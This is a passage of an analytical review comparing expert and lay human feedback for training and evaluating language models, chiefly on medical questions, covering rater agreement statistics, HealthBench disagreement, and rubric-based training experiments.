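$$0.552 + \frac{0.448}{3} \approx 0.70$$

The physicians matched the original labels 60% to 64% of the time, so the two kinds of agreement differ by about 6 to 10 percentage points.

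This calculation treats the match rates as plain percentages, although Lyu and colleagues do not define them. The other candidate is kappa, a measure of agreement that discounts matches due to chance. But the physicians' kappas with one another ranged from 0.42 to 0.51, so a kappa of 0.60 with the users would mean that physicians agreed more with users than with other physicians. Lyu and colleagues report the opposite. (The physicians' overall kappa of 0.47 is too high for 70% agreement between two options, so they could probably also call a tie. The estimates below ignore ties.)

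Lyu and colleagues attribute the gap to systematic differences between clinical and lay preferences. However, the same figures could arise if both groups wanted the same thing and users made more mistakes. Suppose one answer in each pair is better, physicians pick it 82% of the time, users pick it 69% of the time, and all errors are independent. Two physicians would then agree on about 70% of pairs (0.82² + 0.18²), and a physician and a user would agree on about 62% (0.82 × 0.69 + 0.18 × 0.31).

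In this example, the majority vote of three physicians would overturn about a third of the users' labels. More user votes could make up for random mistakes but not for a consistent bias, and the agreement rates do not show which of the two led to the overturned labels. To find out, a developer would have to look at what the overturned pairs have in common.

Besides lacking medical training, visitors to Chatbot Arena also differ from the physicians in that they judge answers to their own questions and know why they asked. Someone who wanted a blood test explained in plain words may have good reason to reject the more thorough answer, and a physician who reads the question later may not see that reason. Ratings from three lay people who had not asked the questions would have shown how much of the gap comes from medical knowledge.

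### Experts and crowdworkers on general questions

MultiPref, a dataset that Miranda and colleagues published in 2024, contains 10,461 pairs of answers from six models. Two crowdworkers and two experts, all hired raters, judged each pair on a five-point scale. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) count 227 annotators in all. Miranda and colleagues call the two groups normal and expert crowdworkers, which suggests that the groups differ less than physicians and the general public do.

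*Diverging Preferences* (2024) counts disagreements about the winner in about 39% of MultiPref pairs, after setting aside pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. That figure combines experts and lay raters, but *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, separates them.

Each group had only two raters, so it had no majority when they disagreed, and the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the pairs. Any comparison of group majorities depends on the rule for breaking these splits. Jha tried several rules, and the share of pairs on which experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners ranged from 2.5% to 29.8%. To avoid this problem, the main analysis keeps only the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too. The groups gave different labels to 23.6% of these pairs. They chose opposite winners on 9.2%, and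 on the other 14.4% one group chose a winner and the other called a tie.

Two pairs of raters from the same group would also contradict each other sometimes. Suppose four judges each find the better answer 82% of the time, like the physicians in the example, and are divided into two pairs. Both pairs unanimously choose the better answer with probability 0.82⁴ ≈ 0.452, both unanimously choose the worse one with probability 0.18⁴ ≈ 0.001, and they unanimously choose opposite answers with probability 2 × 0.82² × 0.18² ≈ 0.044. Among cases where each pair is unanimous, the pairs therefore contradict each other about 9% of the time, even though all four judges are equally skilled. The calculation does not apply directly to MultiPref, which allows ties and whose experts agree less often, but it shows that a reversal rate of 9.2% need not come from expertise.

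Jha's other dataset, MT-Bench, is a test of chatbots with judgments from the benchmark's own authors and from recruited experts, so neither group is a lay crowd. The two groups chose opposite winners on 8.5% of the 246 items where each group was unanimous, almost as often as experts and crowdworkers did in MultiPref. Jha's results are therefore good evidence that individual labels depend on who gives them, but weak evidence that expertise is the reason.

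Better data are hard to find because many datasets do not show how different raters judged the same answer. Jha also tried PRISM, which has only one rater per conversation, and HelpSteer2, which publishes combined scores without recording who gave which.

### Translators and crowdworkers

The same problem arose earlier in machine translation. In 2018 Hassan and colleagues claimed that their system translated Chinese into English as well as human translators, based partly on ratings by bilingual crowdworkers. Other researchers then found that professional translators could tell human from machine translations where crowdworkers could not. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) identifies three weak points in such claims: the choice of raters, missing context, and the way reference translations are made.

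Freitag, Foster and colleagues at Google (2021) then ran a more controlled comparison in *Experts, Errors, and Context*. They had crowdworkers and professional translators rate the same sentences from news translations on the same scale from 0 to 6. The translations came from ten sources, some human and some machine, and the table shows six of them for Chinese to English.

| Source of translation | Crowdworkers' score (rank) | Professionals' score (rank) |
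|---|---|---|
| Human translator A | 5.09 (2) | 4.34 (1) |
| Human translator B | 5.03 (7) | 4.29 (2) |
| VolcTrans (machine) | 5.04 (5) | 4.03 (3) |
| THUNLP (machine) | 5.11 (1) | 3.98 (7) |
| DeepMind (machine) | 5.07 (3) | 3.97 (8) |
| Online-B (machine) | 4.83 (10) | 3.89 (10) |

The professionals rated both human translators clearly above every machine. The crowdworkers ranked a machine first and scored eight of the ten sources between 4.99 and 5.11, though they agreed with the professionals about which two were worst. Some of this difference is noise, because each sentence had three professional ratings and only one crowdworker rating.

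The English-to-German results also suggest a bias. One of the human translations was a paraphrase, made by linguists who reworded an existing translation as freely as they could. The professionals ranked it third, ahead of every machine translation system, while the crowdworkers ranked it fifth, behind two of those systems. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowdworkers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check. The paraphrase is a natural discordant case because it is correct but lacks the surface features that raters expect.

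Freitag and colleagues also had a second group of professionals mark individual errors, with 5 points for most major errors and 1 for most minor ones. This ranked the ten translation sources in mostly the same order as the other professionals' simple scores, so the ranking depended more on who judged than on whether they gave a score or marked errors. However, error marking showed a wider gap between human and machine translations, and the two methods agreed only moderately on individual passages.

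Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite studies from 2010 and 2021 in which crowdworkers' ratings of summaries did not correlate with experts'. They also note that researchers at Anthropic agreed poorly, on average, with the crowdworkers who supplied preferences for the company's early RLHF work.

### What lay raters reward

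In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) looked at which faults crowdworkers penalize. One group of crowdworkers checked 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for ten kinds of error. Another group gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues instructed models to write either assertively or hesitantly, then checked a sample of the texts themselves to estimate the true error rates. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors when the text was assertive. The researchers found fewer factual errors in hesitant texts than in ordinary ones, partly because the hesitant texts were shorter and made fewer claims, but the crowdworkers thought the hesitant texts had more. Ratings of assertiveness and overall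 quality had a correlation of 0.68. The study's "experts" were its three authors, who knew what they were testing, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

Lay readers of medical advice face the same difficulty. For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues collected 150 questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer the public. They had GPT-3, an early language model, answer the same questions, and four physicians graded its answers for accuracy. In one experiment, 96 people without medical expertise rated some of the answers without knowing whether a doctor or GPT-3 had written each one.

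| Average lay rating | Doctors' answers | GPT-3, high accuracy | GPT-3, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1–5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Understood the answer (1–5) | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

People trusted the low-accuracy answers about as much as the doctors' answers and were about as willing to follow them. Clearer writing might explain this, since participants found the doctors' answers harder to understand, and some of the doctors' replies that Shekar and colleagues reproduce contain typing errors and broken sentences. Length does not explain it, because all three kinds of answer averaged between 40 and 47 words. The lay ratings still partly reflected accuracy, since the high-accuracy answers scored slightly higher than the low-accuracy ones on every measure in the table.

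The label "low accuracy" covers answers that most of the physicians graded "maybe" as well as ones they considered wrong. The physicians also knew that a machine had written the answers. When six other physicians graded the machine's and the doctors' answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy. The lay raters may therefore have overlooked fewer real errors than the study's title implies.

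In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on three newer models, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated the same 90 answers to questions from a medical forum on Reddit. The laypeople gave favourable ratings throughout, but they tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated those answers as more accurate. The sample is small, and the two groups rated the answers on different qualities. The physicians rated qualities such as accuracy and potential harm, while the laypeople rated clarity, trustworthiness and how easily they could act on the advice.

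The same thing could happen in law or finance. A client who cannot tell whether a contract clause is enforceable, or whether a fund's fees are high, also has to judge advice partly by how it reads. The gap there could be larger or smaller than in medicine, depending on how often the models make errors that only a specialist would notice and how often specialists agree about them.

### What patients can judge better than doctors

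If accurate answers are harder to understand, the laypeople in the study by Afolabi and colleagues noticed a fault that an accuracy score doesn't measure. *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026) reports a more extreme example, in which patients gave physicians' written answers low average scores of 2.1 for comprehensibility, 2.3 for emotional tone and 2.5 for trust. The expert scores for the same answers were 5.0 for accuracy, style and precision. Unlike the patients' scores, the expert scores don't vary, so they may be a fixed baseline rather than a measurement.

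A reply to the person with jaw pain that mentions "possible referred ischaemic pain" and recommends "urgent evaluation" might satisfy a cardiologist but leave the user unsure whether to call an ambulance. The user knows whether the reply is clear, while a doctor has to guess because they already know the terms. Some of the user votes that Lyu and colleagues' physicians overturned may have reflected how clear the replies were, and a developer who keeps only the physicians' labels loses that information.

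Still, people can feel they understand a wrong answer. Participants in the study by Shekar and colleagues said they understood the low-accuracy answers better than the doctors' replies. One option is to ask each group only about what it can judge, with doctors rating medical content and patients rating clarity.

However, separate questions may not produce fully separate judgments. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers some answers that belonged to a different prompt. The crowdworkers rightly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, even though their instructions were to judge facts regardless of the prompt. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a first impression that affects all their other ratings. A patient who dislikes a blunt answer might also rate it as unclear.

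### From different labels to different models

These comparisons measure a difference in the training signal. None involved training two otherwise identical models, one on each group's labels, so they can't show how much of that difference appears in the trained model.

Some of the disagreement between experts and crowdworkers may cancel out. Jha ranked the six models in MultiPref by each group's labels and got the same order both times, because opposing disagreements largely offset each other in the averages. Having only six models also made a change in the order less likely. Jha estimates a 28% chance that changing the raters would change the rank of at least one of six models, and an 86% chance with ten. A reward model also learns from many labels together, so random disagreements could cancel there too. Jha suspects that reward models would inherit the disagreement between groups, but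 did not train one to test this.

A consistent preference would not cancel out, and weak evidence suggests that crowdworkers' preferences persist in finished models. Jha had three openly available language models judge MultiPref's answers and compared their choices with those of the experts and crowdworkers. All three models agreed more with the crowdworkers. On the main measure, which Jha had chosen in advance and which included all the pairs, the differences were 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points, and two of the three could have been due to chance. The differences were 3.7 to 6.9 points when the analysis included only pairs on which a model gave the same verdict after the answers swapped places. Jha tentatively suggests that developers trained these models on crowdworkers' preferences, but the origin of the models' training data is unknown.

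Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B, which its developer trained with RLHF on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than the other models they tested at the same level of rated quality. Training on raters who reward confidence would be expected to have this effect. But Llama 2 also differs from the other models in size, pretraining data and much else, and any of these differences could have made it sound more confident.

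## Studies of whether experts agree and can state their criteria

Three physicians relabelled pairs of medical answers for Lyu and colleagues and were unanimous on only 55.2% of them. On the rest, a developer who trains on the majority vote overrules one qualified doctor. Expert feedback can give a model a consistent standard only if the experts share one, and they must also be able to put it into words before a rubric can record it.

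### Agreement beyond chance

Two judges can agree often without sharing a standard. If each marks 90% of answers as acceptable without reading them, they will agree on about 82% (0.9² + 0.1²). *Kappa* corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the judges agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for agreement below chance.

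HealthBench provides a worked example. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on whether an answer met a criterion. The verdicts cover 34 criteria for critical behaviours such as emergency referral, which several physicians had validated, according to *Medmarks* (2026). The physicians marked the criterion as met 77.0% of the time and disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Nearly all cases had two graders, so $p_o$ is about 0.775. Chance agreement is 0.77² + 0.23², or about 0.646, which gives

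$$\kappa \approx \frac{0.775 - 0.646}{1 - 0.646} \approx 0.36$$

The physicians' agreement was a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect. This slightly overstates their agreement, because some criteria are easier to meet than others, and two physicians who knew only the criterion would agree more often than the formula assumes. Kappa also depends on the pass rate. If half the answers had passed, the same 77.5% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.55.

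Experts in law and finance agreed more closely. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) is a test built by 182 professionals, with 1,100 tasks and a separate rubric for each. Two experts marked answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 101 of the tasks, and their kappa was 0.589. The study gives no separate figures for law and finance. The experts' macro F1, which averages how well two judges match on "met" and "not met" verdicts, was 0.813. HealthBench's physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 on the same measure, depending on the theme.

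The way the criteria were worded may explain much of the gap. PRBench's rules required each criterion to test one thing and to be objective enough for most readers to agree on the verdict. By contrast, Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models classify HealthBench's shared criteria, and the majority vote put 70% in a category that calls for a value judgment. (The three models agreed only moderately with one another.)

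In PRBench, an independent expert also reviewed each finished rubric and accepted 93.9% of the criteria. That figure is not corrected for chance agreement, and accepting a colleague's list is easier than writing the same list independently. Two lawyers could each approve the other's rubric even if the rubrics rewarded different answers.

### What physicians disagree about

A few unusually strict physicians did not cause much of the disagreement on HealthBench. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in overall strictness accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. The criterion explained 15.8% of the variation in verdicts but at most 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

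They attribute the remaining 81.8% of the variation in verdicts to the individual case and treat it as disagreement. This overstates the disagreement because their model has no term for the quality of the individual answer, so the remainder includes real differences between answers that both physicians noticed. The kappa calculated above implies that about 64% of the variation was not shared between physicians.

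Missing information was the clearest cause of disagreement the researchers found. In a separate exercise, physicians had sorted some of the questions by type of uncertainty. Graders disagreed on 13.2% of cases when the question involved no uncertainty and on 13.4% when medical knowledge was unsettled. When the question was ambiguous or left out relevant facts, they disagreed on 28.0%. A physician who reads "my jaw hurts, what should I take?" may imagine a 24-year-old after dental work, while a colleague imagines a 58-year-old whose jaw hurts when climbing stairs, which can be a sign of heart disease.

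Still, these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The low figure for unsettled medicine may also reflect what the criteria measure, since two physicians can agree that an answer expresses uncertainty and still disagree about which treatment it should recommend.

Disagreement was highest on criteria about seeking context (30.0%) and second highest on emergency referrals (25.8%). Both behaviours matter in the jaw-pain example.

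### Three psychiatrists and one rubric

Mental-health experts can disagree even more. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 answers that four language models gave to invented mental-health messages. They first spent 90 minutes discussing the scales and practising together, then independently rated eight qualities from 1 to 5.

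The study measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the answers. The ICC ranged from 0.087 for how clearly an answer states the limits of an AI ("boundaries") to 0.295 for active listening. By a common convention, values below 0.40 indicate poor agreement.

Interviews showed that Experts A and C, both psychiatrists, disagreed about boundaries because they used different criteria. C gave a high score only if the answer reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Few answers did, and C scored 332 of the 360 as 2. A was satisfied if an answer suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. Of the 170 answers that A scored 4, C scored 163 as 2. Both could state their criterion in a sentence, so the disagreement did not come from difficulty explaining it.

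The disagreement would probably disturb training less than the low ICCs suggest. A consistently stricter rater lowers the ICC, but a reward's effect on training depends on the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt. If A scores two answers 5 and 4 and C scores them 3 and 2, both have ranked them in the same order. On boundaries, C gave almost every answer the same score, so C's strict standard would have had little influence on a trained model. The ICC also falls when the answers are similar in quality, as answers from four recent models may well be.

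Jafari and colleagues emphasise that disagreement was greatest where the stakes were highest. The psychiatrists' scores deviated by an average of 0.598 points on answers that might support suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.461 on answers about attention deficit disorder. The difference is statistically significant, but it is about a seventh of a point on a five-point scale.

Agreement in this field also depends on what the experts rate. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 emotional-support answers, with a kappa of 0.80 for soothing, 0.69 for reframing and 0.40 for endorsement. Because there were so few answers, the confidence interval for endorsement is wide, from 0.04 to 0.64.

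### Nine experts and their stated criteria

In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested whether an expert's description of their own criteria helps a model predict their scores. Nine experts, three of them language-technology researchers and six from the IT industry, scored business proposals that an AI system had generated from patents. They rated six qualities, including technical validity, market size and innovativeness. The test set contained 438 proposals. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the expert's score exactly.

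The researchers used LLaMA-3.1-8B, an openly available model, and adapted it to each expert in four ways. Zero-shot prompting gave the model only the proposal and a description of the quality. Few-shot prompting added some proposals with the expert's scores. Fine-tuning trained the model on the expert's scores. Model editing, done with AlphaEdit, changed selected parts of the model directly.

For the editing, the researchers first supplied only the expert's professional background, then added the criteria the expert claimed to use, and finally the expert's explanations of some example scores. The last two columns show the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with editing on background alone.

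| Expert | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Fine-tuned | Edited, background only | Criteria added | Criteria and reasoning added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8% | 41.8% | 34.2% | 33.8% | +2.0 | +1.6 |
| B | 23.2% | 43.5% | 43.5% | 31.9% | −2.9 | −5.8 |
| C | 2.3% | 10.9% | 29.1% | 23.3% | −2.3 | 0.0 |
| D | 9.4% | 30.4% | 45.9% | 20.3% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| E | 17.5% | 22.8% | 21.5% | 22.8% | −3.5 | −3.5 |
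| F | 15.3% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 28.2% | −0.8 | −3.2 |
| G | 15.0% | 19.1% | 31.0% | 31.7% | −13.3 | −10.0 |
| H | 14.4% | 30.3% | 32.8% | 34.4% | −3.3 | −7.8 |
| I | 14.3% | 22.5% | 33.7% | 38.6% | −4.3 | −12.9 |
| Average | 16.1% | 27.1% | 33.3% | 29.4% | −3.2 | −5.1 |

Adding the stated criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts, raised it for one and left it unchanged for one. Adding the experts' reasoning as well gave the same counts, but accuracy was unchanged for a different expert.

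The editing percentages are consistent with test sets of between 43 and 148 scores per expert. If those are the true sizes, six of the seven drops from adding criteria amount to three scores or fewer, and only expert G's is large. Lin and colleagues also tested the criteria only with AlphaEdit, a method designed to correct facts. A larger model given the criteria in its prompt might have used them better.

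Exact matching is also a weak measure because a model that always gave an expert's most common score would match that expert fairly often without using the proposals. A rise in accuracy may therefore show only that the model has learned how generously the expert scores. That could be why accuracy varied so widely between qualities, from 36% for technical validity to 4% for innovativeness. Random guessing on a five-point scale would be right 20% of the time.

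The experts also disagreed with their own earlier scores. When they rescored some of the proposals about three months later, they gave the same score only 37.5% of the time, though every change was a single point. Lin and colleagues do not state how many scores this covers, but the published percentages are all multiples of one eighth, so there may have been as few as eight. If the figure is roughly right, the fine-tuned models, at 33% on average, predicted the experts' scores almost as well as the experts' earlier scores did.

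Judging business proposals is also unusually subjective, because nobody can look up whether an idea is innovative the way a doctor can check a drug dose. The result is therefore weak evidence about criteria for medical or legal answers.

### Tacit knowledge and later rationalisation

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term *tacit knowledge* for what people know but cannot fully put into words, such as how to recognise a face. Alice Chiao's gut feeling about a patient would be an example. Lin and colleagues suggest that tacit knowledge explains their result. In their view, the experts' criteria may have been accurate but incomplete, because the scores may also have depended on experience and trade-offs that the experts could not describe.

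Their other suggestion is that the criteria were inaccurate. The experts filled in the questionnaires after scoring the proposals, so they may have made up sensible reasons for decisions they had reached in another way.

The two explanations have different consequences for rubrics. If experts leave out some of their criteria, a rubric will reward the right features but miss some, and a model trained on the experts' choices between answers might learn the missing ones. If experts rationalise, the rubric will reward features that never influenced their judgment, and a policy that follows it perfectly will still not match that judgment.

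Researchers could tell rationalisation from tacit knowledge by changing one fact at a time. Suppose an expert claims to give weight to market size. If they give the same score to two versions of a proposal that differ only in market size, the criterion is probably a rationalisation. If the two scores differ, but the expert's other scores follow a pattern that the stated criteria do not predict and that reappears months later, tacit knowledge is more likely.

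Collecting the criteria before the scoring and asking a colleague to apply them would also help. If the colleague could predict the expert's scores but the edited model could not, the problem would be in the model or the editing method.

Experts can evidently write down some of what they look for. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) at Google Research had a physician-led panel review 4,000 real questions to a personal health assistant and agree on more than 100 yes-or-no criteria. An automatic evaluator using these criteria reached a kappa of 0.787 with a separate panel of six experts, compared with 0.431 for one using general principles. Agreement was perfect on questions about the user's health data and lowest, at 0.657, on explanations. These figures do not show how well the experts agreed with one another, because they only compare the evaluator with the experts.

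### Majority votes and schools of practice

If experts disagree because they make independent mistakes, a majority vote improves the labels, just as it does for crowdworkers. For example, if three physicians are each right 82% of the time, their majority vote is right 91% of the time.

If experts disagree because they belong to different schools of practice, the vote depends on who is on the panel. Two psychiatrists like Expert A and one like Expert C would decide that an answer need not mention that it comes from an AI, while a panel with the opposite majority would decide that it must. Recruiting a hundred psychiatrists would show which view is more common among them, but not which is better for patients.

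Voting can even erase the preferences of experts who each have a definite opinion. Suppose one psychiatrist ranks three answers X, Y, Z, another Y, Z, X, and a third Z, X, Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. A Bradley–Terry reward model fits these votes best by giving all three answers the same score, so the policy learns nothing from the rankings.

Jafari and colleagues favour the second explanation. They describe Expert A as putting safety first, Expert B as focusing most on whether the person will seek help, and Expert C as focusing most on culture and context. But the study had only one psychiatrist for each outlook, so the differences could reflect schools of practice or personal habits. The researchers recommend that experts declare their approach before they start rating. If psychiatrists who declared the same approach agreed with one another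 more than with the rest, that would be good evidence that the differences reflect schools of practice.

On HealthBench, stable differences between physicians appear to be small. Borgohain and Mariathas estimated that differences in how each physician read each criterion accounted for roughly 8% of the variation in verdicts. No physician graded the same HealthBench case twice, so it is unknown how much of the remaining variation comes from individual physicians being inconsistent, but it could be a lot. They cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined borderline breast biopsies repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

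Some projects bring in another expert to settle disagreements. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three senior physicians marked the same answers, and the researchers compared each physician's marks with those of the other two. When those two disagreed, a fourth physician decided. This makes sense if one of them has made a mistake, but if they follow different schools of thought, the decision depends on which school the fourth physician follows.

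Jafari and colleagues would instead keep the ratings separate and give more weight to experts whose approach suits the product. A crisis hotline could do this. The choice is harder for the developer of a general chatbot, who does not know whether the next user is in danger or only curious.

### When experts agree and are wrong

Experts can agree closely and still be wrong. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, since such heartbeats can lead to sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then found that patients who took either of two such drugs died more often than patients who took a placebo. A panel of cardiologists in 1985 might have had a kappa close to 1 while rewarding advice to prescribe these drugs, and a model that had learned their reasoning perfectly would have given the same advice.

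Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, argue that medical AI repeats a mistake that medicine began to correct in the 1990s, when it started to put evidence from trials and patient records above the opinions of individual experts. The language models they surveyed had learned from publications and guidelines, and sometimes from patient records, but not from data linking real patients' treatments to their outcomes. They add that when human opinion is the standard, a model that outperforms every expert will appear to make errors.

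HealthBench has drawn similar criticism. *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks* (Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues, 2025) warns that its reliance on expert opinion may build in regional biases and individual clinicians' habits, with the greatest effect in low- and middle-income countries. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival benchmark, argues that HealthBench's criteria are not formally linked to the strength of the medical evidence.

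If physicians write a mistaken criterion, a policy trained on it earns a higher reward for giving worse advice and scores higher on a test written by the same physicians. Checking criteria against guidelines would catch some of these errors, but guidelines are also written by committees of experts and can be wrong. Kaul and Khurshid point out that guidelines often hide uncertainty and differences between patients. They would prefer to train and test models on treatment outcomes. That could work for a choice between two drugs, but it is much harder for a single reply to someone in distress because, as Expert B told Jafari and colleagues, no blood test can show whether a response is good.

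## Training experiments that change the source of the reward

Differences between experts' and lay raters' labels matter to users only if they carry over into the trained model. Researchers can test this by training several copies of one model on the same questions, keeping the same grader, and changing only the source of the reward. A few studies come close to this design, most of them in medicine.

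### Three kinds of rubric for the same 7,034 questions

Lyu and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an openly available model with 4 billion parameters, on the 7,034 medical questions whose answer pairs their physicians had relabelled. Every run used GRPO with eight answers per question, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, graded the answers. The runs differed only in the rubrics used for grading.

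For one run, GPT-5.1 drafted a rubric for each question and nobody edited it. For another, physicians revised those drafts. For the third, GPT-5.1 wrote rubrics using a library of 119 general principles, which the researchers had distilled from the revised rubrics and refined with physicians. Under one principle, when an urgent problem cannot be ruled out, the response should use calm language, give next steps in order, and clearly advise when to seek emergency care.

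The table shows the model's scores before and after each run. LLMEval-Med is a medical test based on patient records and expert-written scenarios, and Arena-Hard-v2 is a general test of 500 difficult prompts with automatic scoring.

| Test | Before training | Machine drafts | Physician-revised | From principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, overall | 40.6 | 46.9 | 51.0 | 51.1 |
| HealthBench-Hard | 5.2 | 21.2 | 22.9 | 24.4 |
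| LLMEval-Med, reasoning | 39.2 | 39.2 | 46.1 | 42.2 |
| LLMEval-Med, safety and ethics | 66.1 | 85.3 | 81.7 | 80.7 |
| LLMEval-Med, language understanding | 49.8 | 52.6 | 55.9 | 52.6 |
| Arena-Hard-v2, hard prompts | 15.0 | 34.9 | 39.7 | 37.0 |
| Arena-Hard-v2, creative writing | 13.2 | 50.5 | 55.3 | 51.0 |

The machine-drafted rubrics produced most of the improvement without the physicians' edits. They account for 6.3 of the 10.4 points gained with the revised rubrics on HealthBench overall, and 16.0 of the 17.7 gained on HealthBench-Hard.

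The remaining 1.7 points on HealthBench-Hard may be noise. In *ConRub-Med*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained a model from the same family and tested it three times on HealthBench-Hard, and its scores had a standard deviation of 1.04 points. If the scores of Lyu and colleagues' models vary as much, the difference between two equally good models would have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points from testing alone. Testing noise is a less likely explanation for the 4.1-point difference on HealthBench overall, because that test has five times as many conversations. But Lyu and colleagues report only one score per condition, and a second training run might have produced a different one.

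Lyu and colleagues believe that the physicians' edits made the model more consistent about triage and emergency referral. The safety scores don't support this, since the model trained on unedited drafts scored highest of the three.

The paper also reports that reasoning changed little, which is true only of the draft rubrics. The drafts left the reasoning score at exactly 39.2, but the revised rubrics raised it by 6.9 points, slightly more than they raised language understanding. If replicated, that gain would be the best evidence in the table that the physicians' edits added something medical that the drafts lacked.

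Much of the improvement may have a different explanation, because training on medical rubrics nearly quadrupled the creative-writing scores, and medical knowledge does not help a model write a story. Lyu and colleagues suggest that rubrics strengthen general habits such as tracking what the user wants and organizing the answer. Alternatively, the grader used in training and the automatic judge of Arena-Hard-v2 may give higher scores to the same surface features.

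The physicians' edits also produced a larger gain over the drafts in creative writing (4.8 points) than on HealthBench overall (4.1 points). Some of the gain may therefore have come from clearer wording, since a vague criterion is hard to grade against in any field. Lyu and colleagues also say that the physicians removed ambiguity.

### The physicians' choices behind the machine drafts

The first two runs both used physicians' choices and differed only in whether physicians also edited the criteria, so they don't compare non-experts with experts. When GPT-5.1 drafted a rubric, its prompt contained the question, both answers and which answer most of the physicians preferred. For the jaw-pain question, the prompt would have shown that doctors chose the ambulance answer, and GPT-5.1 could have inferred why.

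The third run also depended on physicians but took less of their time, because GPT-5.1 could apply the existing 119 principles to new questions without a physician writing or checking each rubric. Lyu and colleagues did this for 16,872 more questions, which raised the scores to 52.9 on HealthBench overall, 27.2 on HealthBench-Hard and 87.2 on safety. On HealthBench-Hard, the extra questions added 2.8 points to the result from principles alone, a larger gain than editing the drafts had produced. In a separate test with a fixed computing budget, training on more distinct questions also worked better than repeating a smaller set.

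The researchers had the users' original labels, but to compare physicians with lay raters they would have needed a run in which GPT-5.1 drafted rubrics from those labels. The users and the physicians' majority had probably picked the same answer on roughly two-thirds of the questions, so the prompts for those questions would have been identical and only the remaining third could have made a difference.

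Even there, GPT-5.1 might have hidden the difference. When told that users preferred the ibuprofen answer, it could write "recommends a painkiller", or it could use its own medical knowledge and write "advises emergency care" anyway. A drafting model with more medical knowledge can write rubrics that depend less on whose labels it receives.

The grader also makes the comparison less clear. Qwen3-32B agreed with GPT-4.1 on 87.6% of 11,446 judgments about HealthBench criteria. Human graders may need expertise too, because non-experts don't always apply a written criterion as an expert would. *Rubricon* (2026), a study of rubric generation, reports that non-experts matched the experts' verdicts on only 64.0% of 367 criteria from ProfBench, a test for professional fields, with a kappa of 0.281.

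### What the model could already do

Lyu and colleagues stopped training when performance levelled off, usually within 20 updates. If the batch size of 64 refers to questions, the policy had seen at most about 1,300 questions by then. That is little material for learning medicine, which fits the view that a reward mostly selects among things the model can already do.

Yang and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because they also tested their principles without any training. They put the principles that suited each question into GPT-5's prompt and scored the answers with the physicians' rubrics from HealthBench. On the health-data tasks, GPT-5's score rose from 22.5% to 49.7% for context awareness and from 54.2% to 65.2% for communication, but only from 64.4% to 68.6% for accuracy.

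GPT-5 could evidently ask for missing details but often did not until prompted. A reward that teaches a model to ask is still useful to patients, but a large rise in the HealthBench score after such training is weak evidence that the model has learned to judge a case as a doctor would.

### Imitating approved answers

Before their main runs, Lyu and colleagues tried supervised fine-tuning on example answers instead of training with a reward. They split HealthBench into 3,000 questions for training and 2,000 for testing. For each training question, GPT-5.1 wrote three example answers, with access to the physicians' rubric, a physician's ideal answer and a draft by Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the model being trained. They then trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct for two passes over the resulting 9,000 answers.

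The model's score on the training questions rose from 41.3% to about 52% and hardly changed after the first pass. Its score on the held-out questions went up and down without lasting improvement. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the model had memorized the rubrics.

One would expect this from narrow imitation. The model had learned to answer questions it had seen in ways physicians would approve, but this did not help it with new ones. If the developer had tested it only on familiar questions, the 11-point gain would have looked like better medical judgment.

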